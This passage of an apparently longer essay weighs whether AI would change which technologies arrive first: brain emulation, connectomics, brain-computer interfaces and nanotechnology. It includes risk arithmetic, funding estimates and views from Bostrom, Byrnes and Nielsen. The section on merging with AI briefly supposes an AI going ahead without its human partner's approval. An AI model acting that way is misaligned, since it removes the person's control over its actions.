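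Moving the laboratory next to the factory saves only another week or so of travel. It saves more time by letting engineers examine a prototype before it is finished. Suppose half the versions have a fault that shows up after four weeks of fabrication, and the engineers need one more week to understand it. They can abandon those versions after five weeks instead of twelve. The project then takes 85 weeks.

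The team could also start new versions before finishing the old ones. The table assumes instant design in every row except the first.

| Plan | Total time |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 140 weeks |
| Instant design | 130 weeks |
| One-day delivery | 121 weeks |
| Laboratory next to the factory | 120 weeks |
| Laboratory next to the factory, with early checks | 85 weeks |
| Laboratory next to the factory, with a new version every four weeks | 48 weeks |
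| Laboratory next to the factory, with two rounds of five versions | 24 weeks |

The last two plans save the most time but give the team fewer chances to learn. If the team starts a version every four weeks, the first results arrive just in time for the fourth version. The fourth version can build on the first, the seventh on the fourth and the tenth on the seventh, so the team has only three chances to correct a mistake and test the correction. With two rounds of five versions, it has only one. These plans work well if the team can list the likely problems in advance and try several solutions at once, but badly if each test reveals an unexpected problem, as happened when Moriarty's group tried to work on diamond.

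Parallel versions also need more factory capacity, which an industrial explosion could provide, though it wouldn't shorten the ten weeks of fabrication.

For implants, testing can take longer than fabrication. If each version of an implant took ten weeks to make and then had to spend six months in an animal, making and testing ten versions one after another would take almost seven years, even if design were instant and the laboratory were next to the factory.

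## Whether AI would change which technology comes first

Slow fabrication and long animal tests limit how soon a technology can arrive, but people also choose which technologies to work on. AI could change those choices by giving people new reasons to want or fear a technology, and by using money and chips that could otherwise go to other technologies.

### Choosing an order for safety

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. He called this differential technological development. He doubted that a ban could completely prevent the development of a profitable technology, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences to be ready before many countries could build weapons.

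Bostrom also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to come before nanotechnology. Superintelligence could speed up work on defences, shortening the period in which people had dangerous self-copying machines but no protection against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom (2003) added in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the dangers of both technologies.

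Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5% risk, and a safe superintelligence would remove the nanotechnology risk. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 14.5%. But if putting nanotechnology first also delays superintelligence by ten years, and safety researchers use that time to halve its risk, the total falls to 9.75%, slightly lower than with superintelligence first. The case for Bostrom's preferred order therefore depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk from superintelligence.

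He later worried more about speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, lists his reasons for thinking that faster progress in chips is probably bad. AI would arrive sooner, developers could build it with less understanding of how it works, and small, careless projects could compete more easily. The same concern applies to better simulation hardware, because the chips that run a brain emulation can also run AI.

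Sandberg finds in *Differential Technology Development* that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities or when few people want it. In 1995, for example, countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s, partly because anyone could copy the code. By this standard, governments could restrict advanced chips, which need enormous factories. Mechanosynthesis is also fairly easy to monitor while it needs specialised microscopes, but a small factory that could copy itself would be much harder to control.

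It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen says he has heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. The interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might give companies and governments influence over people's minds.

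### Byrnes's case for mapping brains

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, argued in 2023 that faster connectomics would make AI safer. In his theory, the cortex and a few other regions run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, including the social instincts behind compassion. He wants researchers to understand the drives long before the learning algorithms. Otherwise, developers might be able to build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone.

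Byrnes thinks wiring maps would help with this order. A map of the cortex mostly records what the brain has learned, like a list of a neural network's parameters, and gives only indirect clues about how it learned. Cheap maps would reveal much more about the hypothalamus and brainstem, because these contain hundreds of specialised circuits that few researchers study unless they matter for a disease.

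Bostrom was less optimistic. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015*, he thought mapping the human connectome might speed up AI but was fairly unlikely to lead to brain emulation. Neither he nor Byrnes quantified the effect.

Byrnes also doubts that emulation could arrive before other human-level AI. Researchers would have to understand the brain's learning algorithms to emulate it, and someone would probably use that understanding to build an AI before the emulation was ready. If complete human connectomes already existed by then, the two might arrive at nearly the same time. With good secrecy and some luck, the emulation team might even have a few years' lead.

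Byrnes's timeline and his expected route to powerful AI both now look less likely. He hoped for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s, but researchers still don't have one for a mouse. He also expected language models to stop improving before they could transform the world, which would have left an opening for brain-like AI, but so far they have kept improving. If the most powerful AI keeps coming from language models, it matters less which part of the brain researchers understand first.

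The Foresight Institute, which funds work on brain emulation, reports that shorter AI timelines led some people to consider speeding up emulation, in the hope that software based on human brains would share human values. Bostrom warns in his book that even if they succeed, someone would probably still build a more powerful AI afterwards, so the world would have to get through two dangerous transitions.

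### Whether partial emulations would speed up AI

One critic argues that partial success in emulation research, anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem, would make things worse. A working emulation of a trustworthy person might help humanity control AI. But researchers would reach that point gradually, and along the way they would learn to reproduce parts of how the brain works, such as how neurons change during learning. AI developers could use those parts long before anyone could emulate a whole person.

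Using machine learning to fill the gaps wouldn't avoid this. Training a missing part to be useful is easier than making it work as it does in a human. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift into something less human but still capable. Keeping the work secret would also be difficult, because the project would need many people for many years.

Some supporters of emulation want the effect that the critic fears. Koene (2024) argues in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* that developers may need new ideas from the brain if AI stops improving even with computing clusters that cost up to $1 trillion. So far, AI has kept improving without such ideas.

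The 2026 estimate of how long emulation would take also includes a calculation of how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's contribution to AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience funding | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time by which AI arrives sooner | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

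The central case gives 3% of 7%, or 0.21%, of a year, which is about 0.8 days. This estimate doesn't depend on the number of years until advanced AI. Over a longer period, neuroscience contributes more to AI in total, but $100 million is a smaller share of that neuroscience, and the two effects cancel out.

The 3% is a judgement based partly on a list of 20 major advances in deep learning. Only two owed a lot to neuroscience, and the more recent dates from 1989. The funding figure is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the same analysis puts the world's spending on basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion a year, which would raise the central result to about two days. If, in addition, a dollar of emulation research helped AI ten times as much as a dollar of other neuroscience, the result would be about three weeks.

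This is good evidence that a small project would do little harm, but weaker evidence about a project large enough to come close to success. The critic accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far and attributes this to how little anyone understands the brain. A company that sets out to find the brain's learning methods and use them in AI is more worrying. According to the critic, a company called Flourish has $500 million to look for the brain's "core algorithm".

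A small project would also do little good. By the same estimate, $100 million spent before advanced AI arrives would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, or nine days. Emulations would arrive too late to help with the transition to advanced AI unless governments paused AI development, so the nine days matter only if they let researchers finish before a pause collapses. If a pause has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and emulation takes T months, finishing Δ months sooner makes the difference with probability

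e<sup>−h(T−Δ)</sup> − e<sup>−hT</sup> ≈ hΔe<sup>−hT</sup>

This is highest when the pause lasts T months on average. When T is 12 and Δ is 0.3, the maximum is about 0.9%. The estimate also gives only a 1% chance that governments agree to a pause and that emulations would be useful during it.

### Merging with AI to keep up

Sam Altman, who co-founded the interface company Merge Labs, wrote in a 2017 blog post that a merge between people and AI was "probably our best-case scenario", because he expected conflict if people and a more capable AI both wanted to be the dominant species. In a passage quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he said the alternative is that humans are the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also predicts an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", because its author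 finds it hard to see how people could otherwise keep their grasp on the world.

OpenAI gave a more modest reason for investing in Merge Labs in January 2026, saying that "progress in interfaces enables progress in computing" (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg put the funding round at $252 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). The funding is evidence that AI is drawing investment into interfaces, but it doesn't show that merging people with AI would work.

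The main difficulty is timing. Even if AI did all the design work, a new implant for paralysed patients might take almost six years to go from prototype to approval, and healthy people would probably have to wait longer. Altman himself imagined high-bandwidth interfaces coming only after AI had sped up science. An interface that depends on advanced AI can't prepare people for the arrival of that AI.

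A faster connection might not help much if people can make only about 10 bits' worth of deliberate choices a second. Their thinking would also remain slow. Suppose an AI takes one second over each step of a task and its human partner needs 100 seconds to check it. Waiting for approval would slow the pair to nearly human speed, but if the AI went ahead without approval, the implant would not have kept the person in control.

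People can also get much of the benefit without surgery. In 2017, Altman wrote that a merge could involve electrodes in the brain, or "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". By 2025, he was predicting that many people would live much as before while some chose to "plug in", which sounds more like a consumer choice than a condition of survival. Truthdig makes a more basic objection, that a successful merger would itself end the human species.

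None of this weakens the case for medical implants. But an implant that also stimulates the brain could make it harder to keep people in control of AI, because whoever controlled its software might be able to influence the user.

### Early or late nanotechnology

In 2015, Bostrom still thought that faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase the risk of a global catastrophe. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, he worried most about an arms race and about someone deliberately releasing machines that copy themselves in the wild. Nanotechnology could also produce better computers and so make advanced AI arrive sooner, leaving less time to make it safe.

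People who would rather wait for AI hope it could help design defences and rules. Suppose human researchers would need five years to build defences after the first dangerous machines appeared. If AI made this work ten times as fast, the dangerous period would last six months. Nielsen objects that AI might help attackers more than defenders, so waiting for it could make the problem worse.

A researcher who reviewed nanotechnology in 2022 opposed speeding it up, because its effects could be dramatic and faster progress might be hard to reverse. But the same researcher favored studying the risks early, and wanted two or three people to spend at least half their time on how to handle the technology. The effective altruism community had been putting at most about half a full-time position into this work. Starting early would help because new researchers need time to learn the subject, and some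 questions can't be answered until others are. The main argument against starting now is that nanotechnology would probably develop slowly and visibly, which would leave time to prepare later. Public discussion could also attract people who want to build it.

That researcher gave nanotechnology a 1–2% chance of arriving by 2040 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The chance that it would arrive by then with AI's help was

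16% × 50% × 40% ≈ 3%

The 16% is the chance of transformative AI by 2040, the 50% is the chance that nanotechnology is possible at all, and the 40% is the chance that AI would then deliver it in time. The first figure looks much too low in late 2026. If it were 80%, the product of the three would be 16%, and nanotechnology would be about ten times as likely to follow transformative AI as to precede it. People who want AI to come first may therefore get that without doing anything. But there would also be less time for early study, and AI might soon do that work better than people.

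### How AI redirects research without a plan

AI also competes with these fields for resources. The 44,000 H100 chips needed to store one human brain emulation could instead run about 2,750 to 5,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy used 8 to 16 chips. Both uses also need memory, which is scarce.

AI is also changing chip design. In a passage that Koene reprints, the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner notes that computing for AI has moved from 64-bit and 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Brain models need more precision for some of their calculations, so they gain less from chips designed for 8-bit numbers.

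The 2026 emulation estimate puts annual spending at $100–200 billion for AI research and development and tens of millions of dollars for brain emulation. But AI also brings money into neuroscience. Merge Labs' single funding round was several times the annual budget for emulation, and Flourish's $500 million was larger still. This money may go more to commercial interfaces and ideas for AI than to faithful copies of a brain.

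Competition for researchers could matter a great deal in a field of fewer than 500 people. AI companies can offer them more money and computing power, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many have left brain emulation or nanotechnology for AI.

There is also no good figure for how much AI has shifted funding towards problems with plentiful data. Such a shift would make sense, because a funder who wanted quick results from AI would choose proteins, which have a large archive of measurements, over mechanosynthesis, which doesn't. Byrnes sees something similar in neuroscience, though this is his impression rather than a measurement. He thinks nearly all the best researchers with a talent for AI study the brain's learning systems and neglect its drives.

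Demand for better AI chips could instead help nanotechnology. The 2022 review gives a rough guess that the world spends $10–100 million a year on work well aimed at advanced nanotechnology. If AI developers put 0.1% of their research budgets into atomic-scale manufacturing, they would add $100–200 million a year. No published figure shows how much extra money AI has brought to such work, or to new chip materials more generally.

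### Whether emulation or nanotechnology would come next

Without advanced AI, it is hard to say which technology would come first. The 2022 review gave a median date of about 2110 for nanotechnology, assuming it is possible. Estimates for human brain emulation run from the late 2040s to around 2125.

With superhuman AI, brain emulation has a clearer technical route than molecular manufacturing, because researchers can already scan small pieces of brain. Nobody has a full list of the steps needed to build a molecular factory.

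But nanotechnology would probably have more customers. It could make chips, medicines and weapons, while AI would remove much of the commercial demand for emulations. At $88,000 an hour, an emulation running at human speed would cost 440 times as much as an expert paid $200 an hour, and the AI that helped create it could probably do the same work for far less. Most of the remaining demand would come from people who wanted to preserve a particular person or study the human mind.

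Brain researchers' chances of emulating a brain might depend on nanotechnology, which Bostrom thought in 2002 would greatly help with emulation. If AI companies paid for molecular machines to build better chips, researchers might later use similar machines to scan a brain.
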